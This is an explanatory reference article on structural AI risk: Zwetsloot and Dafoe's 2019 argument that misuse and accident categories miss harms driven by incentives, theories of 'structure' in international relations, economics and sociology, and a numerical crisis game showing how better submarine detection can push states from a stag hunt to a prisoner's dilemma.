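# Structural AI risk: harm from changed incentives, with no villain and no malfunction

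## The argument that misuse and accident leave something out

Structural AI risk is the risk of harm that arises because artificial intelligence (AI) changes the environment and incentives in which people, companies and states make decisions, or because those incentives shape how they build and use AI. This harm can occur without a malicious user or a malfunctioning machine. A company may have good reasons to automate a task, or an army to buy a faster weapon, but everyone can still end up worse off once other companies or armies respond.

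Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents misses a great deal. Their article, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, appeared in February 2019 on the law and security website Lawfare. Remco Zwetsloot was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Allan Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford. The article offers a distinction, some questions and a handful of examples, but no formal model or new data.

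### Misuse and accidents before 2019

People usually sorted AI risks into two categories. Misuse risk is the risk of harm from someone using an AI system for a harmful or unethical purpose. Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways its makers or users did not intend.

Holden Karnofsky made an early version of the split between misuse and accident in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which explained in 2016 why the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, planned to make AI a major priority. He used "misuse risks" for cases in which very powerful technology reaches authoritarians, terrorists or others who want power, and "accident risks" for cases in which a capable system pursues the goal its programmers wrote down in ways they never expected. A third category, "other risks", covered changes that follow from the widespread use of AI rather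 than from any particular accident or misuse. His main example was automation that worsens inequality and employment. He tentatively gave this category lower priority because he expected such changes to be gradual, less extreme in their damage and somewhat less neglected.

The standard reference on accidents is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which defines them as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. Its running example is an imaginary cleaning robot. If the designers reward the robot only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way, it will probably knock the vase over. The designers didn't want the vase broken, but they gave it no value in the robot's objective. The paper sorts such failures by where in the process things went wrong, and every place on its list is in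 the system's design or training.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report by 26 authors including Dafoe, is the counterpart for misuse. It covers all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. One of its examples is spear phishing, a fraud in which the attacker studies a particular victim and then writes to them posing as a friend or colleague. Good spear phishing takes skilled labour, which limits how many people can do it and whom they target. If AI does the research and the writing, more attackers can do it and more victims become worth the effort.

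Brundage and colleagues explicitly left two kinds of threat out of their report, though they called them real, important and urgent. The first was indirect threats, such as those that might follow from mass unemployment. The second was threats from the interaction of actors who mean no harm. They gave two examples of these: competing groups that skimp on AI safety to gain an advantage, and conflicts that spiral out of control because autonomous weapons act ever faster. Karnofsky also noted the danger of institutions "racing" to deploy AI, but as something that makes accidents likelier. Competition among well-meaning developers was therefore a factor in accidents in one text and out of scope in the other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe set out to fill roughly this gap.

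### The last link in the chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that any harm has a chain of causes behind it, and that people who think in terms of misuse and accidents tend to look at the end of that chain, at the person who misused the technology or the system that did something unexpected. Where they look affects which remedies they consider. If they blame a user, they think of ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment to deter others. If they blame a system, they think of making systems more robust and easier to understand. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't oppose these remedies, but they argue that the chain is often much longer, and that people who inspect only its last link will overlook both causes and opportunities to intervene.

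This description of the earlier literature is a little harsh. Brundage and colleagues do look at causes further back than the attacker. They argue that AI changes the costs of spear phishing, and so changes who attacks and whom they target. Their scope excluded people with no wish to hurt anyone, and the 2019 article's real novelty is applying the same reasoning to them.

Technology can also contribute to harm further back in the chain of causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that it can make harm more likely by quietly changing people's surroundings and the rewards they face, which together the paper calls the "structure" of the situation. Social scientists use "structure" in several senses, which the next section separates; here it means the features of a situation that shape what actors can do and which actions are rewarded, as distinct from the actors' own motives and abilities. The paper's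 example is the First World War. On one well-known interpretation, Europe's railways contributed to the outbreak and scale of the war because their interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. If that interpretation is right, the railways helped cause a catastrophe even though they ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use counterfactuals to contrast structure with agency, asking what would have to be different for the harm not to happen. Someone worried about misuse imagines a malicious person with other motives, other incentives or no access to the tool. Someone worried about accidents imagines a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Both imagine one agent who could have made the harm much less likely by acting differently. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations a change in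 one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk, because the same incentives would have led someone else to do much the same thing.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the problem to an avalanche, and suggest that asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the avalanche off. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, explains that many people might set it off, so preventing it by controlling people means stopping every one of them, whereas attention to the steepness of hiking trails deals with all of them together. The comparison works well up to a point, but unlike hikers, who do not make the mountain, competing companies and states create much of the pressure they put on one another. This matters when asking whether any of them could have eased it.

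If the slope is what counts, the analyst needs to know how a new technology might steepen it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a list of questions to ask:

- Does the technology make defensive and offensive actions overlap, so that it becomes harder to tell an aggressor from someone who only wants to be safe?
- Does it produce capabilities that have both civilian and military uses and could spread easily?
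- Does it leave people less certain of their situation, or likelier to misread one another?
- Does it give someone a new way to profit at the public's expense, or force a choice between making a system safe and making it perform well?
- Does it make a competition look more like one in which the winner takes everything?

None of these questions is about anyone's character. If the answer to the one about winner-take-all competition is yes, for example, even a careful developer would have a new reason to hurry.

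Dafoe gave a slightly different list in the slides for a talk of the same year. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019) sets eight "structural sources of risk" beside accidents and misuse: diffuse harms and benefits, high uncertainty, a fast-moving problem, irreversible achievements, unclear responsibility, dual-use and broadly available technology, highly technical subject matter, and competitive incentives. The same eight items appear earlier in the slides as properties that make AI hard to govern. The idea was loosely defined from its first year, because the list mixes different sorts of factors. Competitive incentives can push people toward risk, while highly technical subject matter hampers those who would govern AI without obviously changing the incentives of those who build it.

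### Two directions

Zwetsloot and Dafoe divide the structural perspective into two questions. One is whether AI could change political, social and economic conditions in ways that press decision-makers, "even well-intentioned and competent ones", into harmful or risky choices. The leading example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. If AI helps one state find another's missiles and submarines, the threatened state has a reason to escalate early in a crisis. Even if the fighting that followed involved no AI system, AI would have raised the risk of war by changing the situation the leaders faced.

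The other question is how structure affects AI. Conditions such as market competition, career pressure or rivalry between states affect how people design and deploy AI systems, and the resulting harm may at first look like simply an accident or misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a fatal collision in 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to the article, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors.

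*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* gives the two directions plainer names. AI's effect on structure becomes "'non-AI' risks partly caused by AI", since the immediate cause of harm may have nothing to do with AI. Structure's effect on AI becomes "AI risks with structural causes", which can include misuse. In the post's example, researchers publish their models because they gain reputation by doing so or are required to, the models spread, and someone may then use them to generate misinformation. An ordinary professional incentive can thus contribute to harm by a malicious user.

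Incentives can shape how AI is used, and its use can in turn change incentives. For example, a state that adopts a faster autonomous weapon because it fears its rivals changes the incentives those rivals face.

The article's examples, with the mechanism that Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose for each, are these:

| Example | Place in the argument | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| European railways, 1914 | Illustration from before AI | Interlocking schedules demanded fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation |
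| Nuclear second strike | AI's effect on structure | Better data collection and processing exposes hidden forces, so states feel pressure to escalate first |
| Cyber operations | AI's effect on structure | AI helps attack more than defence, so actors break into each other's networks early |
| Monopoly | AI's effect on structure | Returns that increase with scale favour big companies |
| Job loss | AI's effect on structure | Replacing labour with capital becomes more attractive |
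| Privacy | AI's effect on structure | Collecting, distributing and selling data becomes easier |
| Uber crash, 2018 | Structure's effect on AI | Career and market pressure led engineers to accept safety risks |
| Military autonomy | Structure's effect on AI | Rivalry makes gains in speed feel essential despite the risk of accidents |

### What follows for policy, and what the authors did not claim

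If a situation encourages risky action, the remedy has to change the situation for everybody in it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts often do this through regulation and legal liability, and the biggest obstacle tends to be regulators' lack of resources and competence. No overarching authority can do this between countries, so states would have to build norms and institutions themselves. To do that, they must see the problem in roughly the same terms, agree on what to forbid, have the technology to check who complies, and have enough political power to threaten punishment credibly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that states have sometimes managed this, at least for a while. They also want the discussion to include social scientists and historians, who study how war, segregation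 or climate change can come about without anyone necessarily intending it.

Their claims are more modest than later uses of the phrase "structural risk" might suggest. They ask analysts to study structural risks alongside misuse and accidents. They do not estimate how much of the danger from AI is structural, or rank it against the rest. They say that the plausibility of the nuclear scenario "remains to be seen" and that scholars still debate how important the railways were as a cause of the war. They allow that malice could also be behind escalation in a crisis or the erosion of privacy, and that more and better engineers at Uber might have helped. They add that a structural perspective could reveal benefits of AI as well as dangers, but they do not explore the benefits.

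It is less clear whether the article describes a kind of risk or a way of looking at risk. Most of it refers to a "perspective", and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* insists on that reading. But the article's closing paragraph refers to "structural risks" as if they could be counted, and a later section of this report covers the dispute that followed. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) still contains the complaint that the common division into misuse and accidents neglects structural risks, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks", which include effects on labour markets and human autonomy.

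### Four tests

This idea is flexible enough to fit almost any bad outcome that has a technology somewhere in its history. To avoid applying it too loosely, the sections on the examples ask the same four questions about each case. The questions draw on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article and on a later definition in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-authored. Neither text sets them out as a list; the checklist is this reference's own.

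1. Did AI change what the actors had reason to do? This is AI's effect on structure in the form of a question. Where the causes run the other way, and old incentives shape a new system, the answer may be "no" in a case that Zwetsloot and Dafoe would still count.
2. Was the harm unintended, and was the system working as designed? A "no" to either half means that misuse or accident already explains at least part of what happened.
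3. Would different conduct by one actor have left the risk much the same? Zwetsloot and Dafoe speak of the level of risk, which one actor's restraint might lower a little without removing. Shah and colleagues speak of the harm itself, and require that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (roughly, its fidelity to its developer's intent) or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.
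4. Would the parties have preferred an outcome that none of them could reach alone? Zwetsloot and Dafoe end on the thought that structural risks are collective risks, so that even rivals can gain by dealing with them together. Where one party gains from the harm and would refuse any bargain to end it, that hope of mutual gain disappears, even if incentives caused the harm.

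## What "structure" means in international relations, economics and sociology

Zwetsloot and Dafoe call their perspective structural because it deals with what social scientists often refer to as "structure". They do not say which social scientists they mean, and political scientists, economists and sociologists have competing theories of structure. Under two of the best-known definitions, a new technology is not part of structure. AI could then change structure only indirectly, if at all, and half of the 2019 argument would need rewording.

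### Waltz leaves technology out

Kenneth Waltz's definition is the strictest of these. Waltz was an American political scientist who founded neorealism, also called structural realism. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he tried to explain why states with very different governments behave so similarly, arming themselves, distrusting one another and allying against any state that is growing too strong. He argued that they do so because they share a situation, which he described using three features.

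The ordering principle is how the parts of a system are arranged in relation to one another. Within a country, a government has authority over everyone else. No one has that authority over countries, a condition Waltz called anarchy, meaning the lack of a ruler rather than disorder. The differentiation of units is the division of labour among the parts. A court and a parliament do different jobs, but every state taxes, polices and defends itself, so Waltz thought this feature could be left out of a description of international structure as long as anarchy lasted. The distribution of capabilities is how much power each unit has relative to the others. In practice, Waltz measured it by counting the great powers.

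A change in that count is a good example of what he meant by structural change. When there are more than two great powers, each has to rely on alliances as well as its own efforts, and must judge the strength of several rivals and guess how firmly each coalition will hold together. These judgments are easier when there are only two. Such a change can alter how states behave even if nobody's character changes.

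Waltz deliberately kept the definition this bare, leaving out ideology, forms of government, trade and technology. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he wrote that big changes in the means of transport, communication and war strongly affect how states interact, but that they "occur at the unit level", that is, among the states and not in the arrangement between them. He thought nuclear weapons were the greatest such change in modern history, perhaps in all history. They decisively changed how some states provide for their security, but they did not create a world government, so for Waltz the anarchic structure stayed as it was.

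Waltz's definition fits the 2019 article badly. The article's opening illustration is the railway network of 1914, a change in the means of transport, which Waltz would count as a change in the units, not in the structure. He would accept AI as a cause of structural change only if it gave one state so much power, or took so much from another, that the number of great powers changed. The smaller shifts that Zwetsloot and Dafoe mostly describe, such as better tracking of missiles or easier intrusion into computer networks, would not qualify.

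Waltz's idea still appears in the article. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say international remedies are difficult because there is no authority over states, which is what Waltz means by anarchy. They treat it as a standing condition that shapes what states do with AI, and nothing in the article implies that AI might remove it.

Donnelly (2023), in *The Tripartite Conception of Structure*, writes that scholars of international relations still largely take Waltz's three-part definition of structure for granted, and argues that it is neither accurate nor fruitful. Waltz defended the definition on the grounds that a theory should pick out a few big things. But a theory built on anarchy alone does not easily explain why some periods are so much more dangerous than others, since anarchy was the same in all of them.

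### Jervis and Snyder bring weapons back in

Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, had taken up that difficulty a year before Waltz's book. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) also starts from anarchy, and asks why, if the picture is so gloomy, we are not all dead. His subject is the security dilemma, a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to be safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, so it threatened them whether or not the British wished them harm.

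Jervis argues that two variables determine how severe this dilemma is. One is the balance between offence and defence. He defines offence as having the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He separates two questions that people tend to conflate. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack, which mostly affects arms races. The second is whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike first or to wait, which affects what happens in a crisis. When defence is clearly cheaper than offence, each side can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one of its own, and the arms race gradually stops.

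The other variable is whether states can tell offence and defence apart. If the weapons that protect a state are useless for attack, it can make itself safer without frightening its neighbours, and states that are content with what they have can recognise one another. Jervis rates this variable above the first because an advantage for the defence only eases the dilemma, while a clear difference between offensive and defensive postures comes close to abolishing it.

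Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman who took part in the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Jervis concedes much of this. Anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive, since they have to wait for enemy planes to come to them, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences that covered the battlefield. But he maintains that some cases are clear. A fort cannot occupy another country's territory, so a country that relied on fortifications and a few troops to hold them would give its neighbours little to fear.

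Jervis names technology and geography as the two main things that decide whether offence or defence has the advantage, and his examples show the two working together. In 1903 the British prime minister, Arthur Balfour, took comfort from Afghanistan's lack of railways and shortage of roads, which kept Russia from using its much larger army against the frontier of British India. A Russian railway would have removed that protection without any change in Russia's aims.

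Jervis adds that governments act on what they believe the balance between attack and defense to be. Before 1914 most of them thought that attack had the advantage, and they built their alliances and war plans on that belief. In the war, trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage. A technology can therefore change how states behave even when they are mistaken about what it does. This matters for any claim about AI and war, since most such claims concern weapons that nobody has used at scale against an equally strong opponent.

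Jervis calls these two things variables and leaves open how they relate to Waltz's structure. Glenn Snyder later proposed a place for them in *Process Variables in Neorealist Theory* (Snyder, 1996). He admired the economy of Waltz's theory but thought it dealt only in passing with how structural pressures affect behaviour. Joseph Nye had already pointed to two influences that had no place in the theory, incentives unrelated to power and states' ability to communicate and cooperate, and called them "systemic process". Snyder wanted to keep the word "process" for states' dealings with one another, so he put Nye's two influences into a new class, "structural modifiers", together with institutions, norms and military technology such as nuclear weapons.

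A modifier changes the effects of structure without changing the structure itself. *How cyberspace affects international relations*, a journal article that applies Snyder's idea to computer networks, explains this with geography. It is hard to send an army across an ocean, so two rivals separated by one feel the pressure of anarchy less sharply than two that share a border, though the ocean doesn't make either state aggressive or peaceful. Nuclear weapons work similarly. Only a few states built them, but they make war less likely among all the states that have them, and even among the smaller states that depend on those powers.

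This is a fair reply to Waltz's "unit level". A unit-level factor, in the ordinary use of the term, is something like a country's constitution or its president's temperament, and it usually explains only that country's behaviour. A weapon that changes the calculations of states that do not own it seems to belong elsewhere. The cyberspace article suggests that the idea might extend to AI and autonomous weapons. It also cautions that modifiers leave anarchy and the distribution of power in place, so a new technology does not by itself show that the old rules of statecraft no longer apply.

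Snyder's definition is the closest in international relations to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe need. But he devised it for states under anarchy, and several of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples involve neither. For example, a company that replaces clerks with software operates under a government, as do its rivals. Economics is a more natural place to look for a definition that fits those cases.

### North separates the rules from the tools

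Douglass North, an economic historian who shared the 1993 Nobel prize in economics, gave institutional economics its standard definition of institutions in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990). He defines them as the rules of the game in a society. They include formal rules, such as laws, property rights and contracts, and informal ones, such as conventions and codes of conduct, along with whatever makes people keep to them. North treats companies, political parties and unions as players in the game rather than as institutions. He holds that institutions structure the incentives in political, social and economic exchange, which sounds very close to the 2019 article.

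North's theory separates technology from institutions, which are rules, though together they determine what it costs to produce and trade something. His earlier study of ocean shipping between 1600 and 1850, published in 1968, shows why the distinction is useful. North found that freight became much cheaper over that period mainly because piracy declined and trade was better organised, rather than because ships improved. The Dutch already had a cheap cargo ship with a small crew, the flute, by about 1600. It carried little or no armament, so owners could not safely send it where pirates were active. They used the design much more widely only decades later, once the seas were safer.

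On this definition, too, "AI changes structure" is wrong if taken literally. If AI makes personal data much cheaper to collect and sell, one of the examples in the 2019 article, privacy law stays the same. In North's account, though, technology can change the rules indirectly. When relative prices change, some players find that they would gain from different rules, and those with enough bargaining power press for them. Data brokers might lobby for looser laws, or voters for tighter ones. If either group succeeded, AI would be one indirect cause of the institutional change, which might come years later.

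North's vocabulary fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of remedies better than their account of causes. The domestic remedies they describe, regulation and legal liability, are rules of the game in North's exact sense. Their 2019 article thus relies on a concept close to Waltz's for the lack of authority between states and one close to North's for the remedies within them, but neither captures what they mean when they say that AI affects structure.

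### Giddens and Wendt put people inside the structure

Sociologists have been less concerned with how technology fits into structure than with how people do. In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), the British sociologist Anthony Giddens defined structure as rules and resources that people draw on when they act and sustain by acting. His usual example is language. Speakers need the rules of grammar to form sentences, and by speaking they help keep the language alive, though they rarely intend to. Giddens stressed that structure enables people as well as constraining them, since without grammar nobody could say anything.

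Technology can become part of structure through what he calls "resources." Some resources consist of command over people and others of command over material things, including tools and technology. A thing becomes a resource only when people make it part of what they do. For example, a face-recognition camera becomes part of a city's structure when the police plan their patrols around it and residents begin to change their routes.

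Alexander Wendt, an American political scientist, brought this way of thinking to international relations in a 1987 article, *The Agent-Structure Problem in International Relations Theory*. He argued that Waltz takes states as given and describes structure as the pattern they form, so his theory cannot explain where states and their interests come from. In his view, the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein's world-systems theory has the opposite fault, because it starts from the capitalist world economy as a whole and treats states as little more than its products. Wendt proposed instead that agents and structures make each other. A government is sovereign partly because other governments treat it as sovereign. When they exchange ambassadors with it and respect its borders, they also maintain the system of sovereign states that gives them their own standing.

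This complicates the neat contrast between structure and agency on which Zwetsloot and Dafoe rest their argument. If agents continually remake the structure they act in, a company that feels compelled to hurry by its competitors also gives some of them a reason to hurry. The philosopher Iris Marion Young, discussed later in this report, asked whether taking part in such a process makes anybody answerable for its results. For the definition, one can treat the structure as fixed when asking what a single firm should do this month, but not when asking where the pressure came from.

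### Environment and incentives as the payoffs of a game

The 2019 article's sense of "structure" doesn't quite match any of the four traditions. The article describes it as "environment and incentives", and the best guide to what that means is the list of questions that Zwetsloot and Dafoe want analysts to ask about a technology. These questions can be compared with the parts of a game in economics, which are the players, the options open to each, what each player knows, and the payoff, or value, that each receives from every combination of choices.

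Two of the questions are about payoffs. One, whether a technology forces a choice between safety and performance or opens a way to profit at the public's expense, is about how much an actor now gains by being careless. The other, whether competition has become more like winner-take-all, is about how much worse it is to come second. The question about capabilities that spread easily is about which players have which options, and the one about uncertainty and misunderstanding is about what players know. The remaining question, whether defensive and offensive actions now overlap, is almost word for word Jervis's second variable. The worry about cyber attack outpacing cyber defence corresponds to his first.

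The resemblance to Jervis goes beyond vocabulary. He uses games throughout, in particular the Stag Hunt, in which hunters all eat well if they cooperate but any one of them may run off after a rabbit, and the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. He asks what would make two players more likely to cooperate. Most of his answers are changes to the payoffs: a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from defecting alone, and a larger loss if both defect. He also includes each side's expectation of what the other will do. Technology can change any of these factors.

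At least one government has weighed its choices in terms of payoffs, as theorists do. In a footnote, Jervis describes a memorandum that a British general wrote in 1903 for the Committee of Imperial Defence on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The general reasoned that if Britain built and Russia did not, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia built and Britain did not, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. He recommended building the line.

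Jervis remarks that the general never mentions the case in which neither side builds. By the general's own reasoning, that case was better for Britain than the one in which both built, since Britain was equally safe in each and not building cost nothing. The general described how the railway affected Britain's situation without mentioning Russian malice or British ambition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe need "structure" to mean only this kind of situation, which a railway or an AI system can change.

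This meaning is very broad, because every invention changes somebody's payoffs. Even a better lock changes a burglar's. If that were enough, all technological risk would be structural and the word would no longer distinguish one kind of risk from another. Snyder's modifiers suggest a sensible limit, which is that the change should affect whoever occupies a certain position and not just one person with unusual aims. A lock that defeats one burglar wouldn't meet this test, but a tool that makes every firm in an industry lose money unless it cuts its testing time is the sort of case the article is about. Some cases will be borderline, but the test still excludes a good deal. Philosophers of science have stricter accounts of what makes an explanation structural, which bear on the later question of whether structural risk is a separate kind of risk.

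### A cheaper way to find submarines

Suppose someone invents an AI system that sifts sensor data and makes it far cheaper to find submarines at sea. This is a version of the nuclear example in the 2019 article, and Jervis had thought about the same problem in the 1970s.

Submarines with nuclear missiles interested Jervis because they came close to separating offence from defence. A land-based missile could destroy the other side's cities in retaliation, but it could also destroy the other side's missiles in a surprise attack, so each country had reason to fear the other's stock. Submarine missiles of that period were probably not accurate enough to hit many military targets, and they were not the main weapon against other submarines. Each side could therefore build as many as it liked without giving the other a military need to respond. The hard part of escaping retaliation was finding the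 other side's submarines. That took quite different equipment, which Jervis reasoned a state content with its position could choose not to develop.

He saw two difficulties with this. A state that does no research on hunting submarines cannot know how safe its own are. And navies hunt submarines for other reasons, such as protecting merchant ships in a long war, so that the same equipment serves a defensive task and an offensive one. A cheap detector makes both difficulties worse. It favours whoever would strike first, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a fleet that carries it is guarding convoys or looking for missiles. Here is how each meaning of structure would classify it:

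| Whose meaning | What structure consists of | Where the detector belongs | Has structure changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waltz | Anarchy, the functions of states, the distribution of power | Unit level | No, unless the number of great powers changes |
| Snyder | Waltz's structure, with modifiers beside it | Structural modifier | No, but its effects have |
| North | The rules of the game | Technology, which affects costs | No, unless states write new rules in response |
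| Giddens and Wendt | Rules, resources and relations that people sustain by acting on them | A resource, once navies use it | That depends on what the navies do and how the states regard one another |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Environment and incentives | Part of the situation that leaders face | Yes, as soon as leaders believe that it works |

All of them could agree on the facts, including that a leader whose submarines are no longer safe has less reason to wait in a crisis (the next section gives a numerical example). They would disagree about what needs explaining, and so about where to look for a remedy. Someone who follows Waltz would expect rivalry to continue whatever agreement the navies sign, because no higher authority exists to enforce it. Snyder's category and North's theory both point to arms control, and North's would direct attention to who gains from a treaty and who could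 enforce it. Jervis thought it might be in America's interest to give up some of its ability to hunt submarines to reassure the Soviet Union.

Wendt's approach reveals a gap in the sense of "structure" that Zwetsloot and Dafoe use. He observed in a later article that five hundred British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. Similarly, if the American navy learned to find British missile submarines, hardly anyone in London would feel pressed to launch early, but the same ability used against Russian or Chinese submarines would alarm Moscow or Beijing. The technology is the same in both cases, so anyone who writes down the payoffs has to take them partly from the history between the two countries.

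## How a technology can change choices without changing anyone's motives

A new technology can give a government a reason to attack a rival even if neither its goals nor its trust in that rival has changed. A small game with numerical payoffs can show how.

Suppose two states with a long history of suspicion are in a crisis. Each must choose between Hold (keep its forces back) and Strike (attack first), and neither can see the other's decision before making its own. Since the two are in the same position, one table of payoffs serves for both:

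| Own choice | The other state holds | The other state strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 4 | 0 |
| Strike | *a* | 1 |

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, each state gets 4 if both hold, 1 if both strike, and 0 if it holds while the other strikes. A state that strikes while the other holds gets *a*, which depends largely on how much of the rival's arsenal survives to hit back. An AI system that found more of the rival's missiles beforehand would raise *a*. The other payoffs stay fixed.

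### From 3 to 3.8 to 5

When *a* = 3, a state that is sure its rival will hold gets 4 by holding and 3 by striking, so it holds. If it is sure its rival will strike, it gets 0 by holding and 1 by striking, so it strikes. The game therefore has two equilibria, sets of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Both states hold in one and strike in the other, and each prefers the peaceful one.

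If a state thinks the other side will strike with probability *p*, holding is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average and striking is worth *a*(1 − *p*) + *p*. Striking is better when *p* is greater than (4 − *a*)/(5 − *a*). The numerator is what the state loses by striking a rival that would have held. The denominator is that loss plus 1, the amount the state gains by striking a rival that was about to strike. At *a* = 3 the threshold is one half, so the state strikes only if it thinks an attack is more likely than not.

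Suppose better detection raises *a* to 3.8. Peace is still worth more to each state than a successful surprise attack, but the threshold has fallen to one in six. Suppose also that each government has always seen a one-in-five chance that the other would strike regardless, because a hardliner might take over or a warning system might fail. At *a* = 3, holding is worth 3.2 and striking 2.6, so each government holds. At *a* = 3.8, holding is still worth 3.2, but striking is worth 3.24. Each government can also work out that the other has done the same calculation, which turns a one-in-five worry into near certainty, so both strike and get 1.

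When *a* rises to 5 and nothing else changes, striking is better whatever the other state does, so doubt about the other no longer matters. Striking yields 5 rather than 4 if the other holds, and 1 rather than 0 if the other strikes. Both states therefore strike and get 1 each, although both would have got 4 by holding.

Changing another payoff could have had a similar effect. Jervis thought that fear of being exploited, of cooperating while the other side does not, drives the security dilemma more than anything else. In the crisis game, the payoff for being exploited is the 0 in the top row. If *a* stays at 3 and this payoff falls from 0 to −4, the threshold again drops to one in six. If it rises above 1, because the state can absorb an attack and recover, a state that prefers peace to a surprise victory has no reason to strike. Jervis observed that states in this position can wait and see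 what the other does. Technology that hides or protects weapons can therefore calm a crisis by changing the payoffs, just as a detector can inflame one.

### Stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas

The game has a different name on each side of *a* = 4. With *a* = 3 the crisis is a stag hunt, one of the two games Jervis used. He ranks a hunter's results in the same order, from best to worst: everyone hunts the stag, the hunter chases a rabbit alone, everyone chases rabbits, and the hunter waits for a stag that the others have abandoned. In the strictest version a rabbit is worth the same whatever the others do, which here would mean *a* = 1. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt*, also applies the name to games in which a lone rabbit hunter does a little better when the others hunt the stag, since nobody competes for the rabbit.

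Once *a* passes 4, the crisis becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of its four payoffs, from best to worst: exploiting a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector. At *a* = 5, the crisis game's payoffs in that order are 5, 4, 1 and 0. Each player can see from its own payoffs alone that defecting is better, without comparing its gains with the other player's.

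A stag hunt is a coordination problem. The players agree on which result is best, and each will do its part if it expects the others to, so reassurance can solve it. Jervis suggests inspections, or breaking a big bargain into many small ones so that each side can check the other and loses little if the other cheats. Reassurance is useless in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because a state that is certain its rival will hold has even more reason to strike. Keeping the peace then requires lowering *a* or punishing whoever strikes. Jervis notes that each player would give up its own power to defect if the others lost theirs too.

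The two games also differ in why a state would attack. Jervis says that players in the prisoner's dilemma have offensive as well as defensive reasons to defect. A state with *a* = 5 would attack even a rival it knew to be peaceful, which is hard to call self-defence unless the state is guarding against what the rival may want in ten years. In the stag hunt, at *a* = 3.8, a state attacks only out of fear. The stag hunt therefore better fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim that insecure nuclear forces would press even "defensively motivated" states to escalate.

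The pressure can also start on just one side. Suppose only one state has the new detector, so its *a* is 5 and the other's is still 3. The state with the detector will strike. The other, knowing this, does better by striking than by waiting, so both strike and get 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma, because the weaker party has to know the stronger one's payoffs and expect it to act on them. If the two states would otherwise have kept the peace, the detector's owner ends up worse off than if nobody had built it. The owner would gain by giving the detector up if it could prove to its rival that it had.

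A crisis can take other forms too. *GT-HarmBench (2026)*, a set of game-theory tests for AI systems, starts from the 144 strategically different games that two players with two choices each can face. It concentrates on six of the 12 that are symmetric, including Chicken, in which the worst result comes when neither player gives way. The crisis game becomes Chicken if *a* is 5 and a war that both states start is worth −1. Each state would then strike if it expected its rival to hold, and hold if it expected its rival to strike. A technology that made weapons both more accurate and more destructive could move a crisis from the prisoner's dilemma to Chicken. The likely victim would then be the state that had more convincingly shown itself to be patient.

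### A definition

Nobody appears to have published a formal definition of structural AI risk. Shah and colleagues give a verbal one and name "incentives, culture, etc." as the drivers. The closest formal work is *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper written with the help of AI systems. Dasdan defines a "structural tragedy" by five conditions: (1) several actors decide independently; (2) each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage that harms the others somewhat; (3) each does better by seeking the advantage, whatever the others do; (4) everyone would prefer universal restraint to universal advantage-seeking; and (5) something, such as the lack of a central authority, makes restraint hard to enforce. He argues that AI development meets all five.

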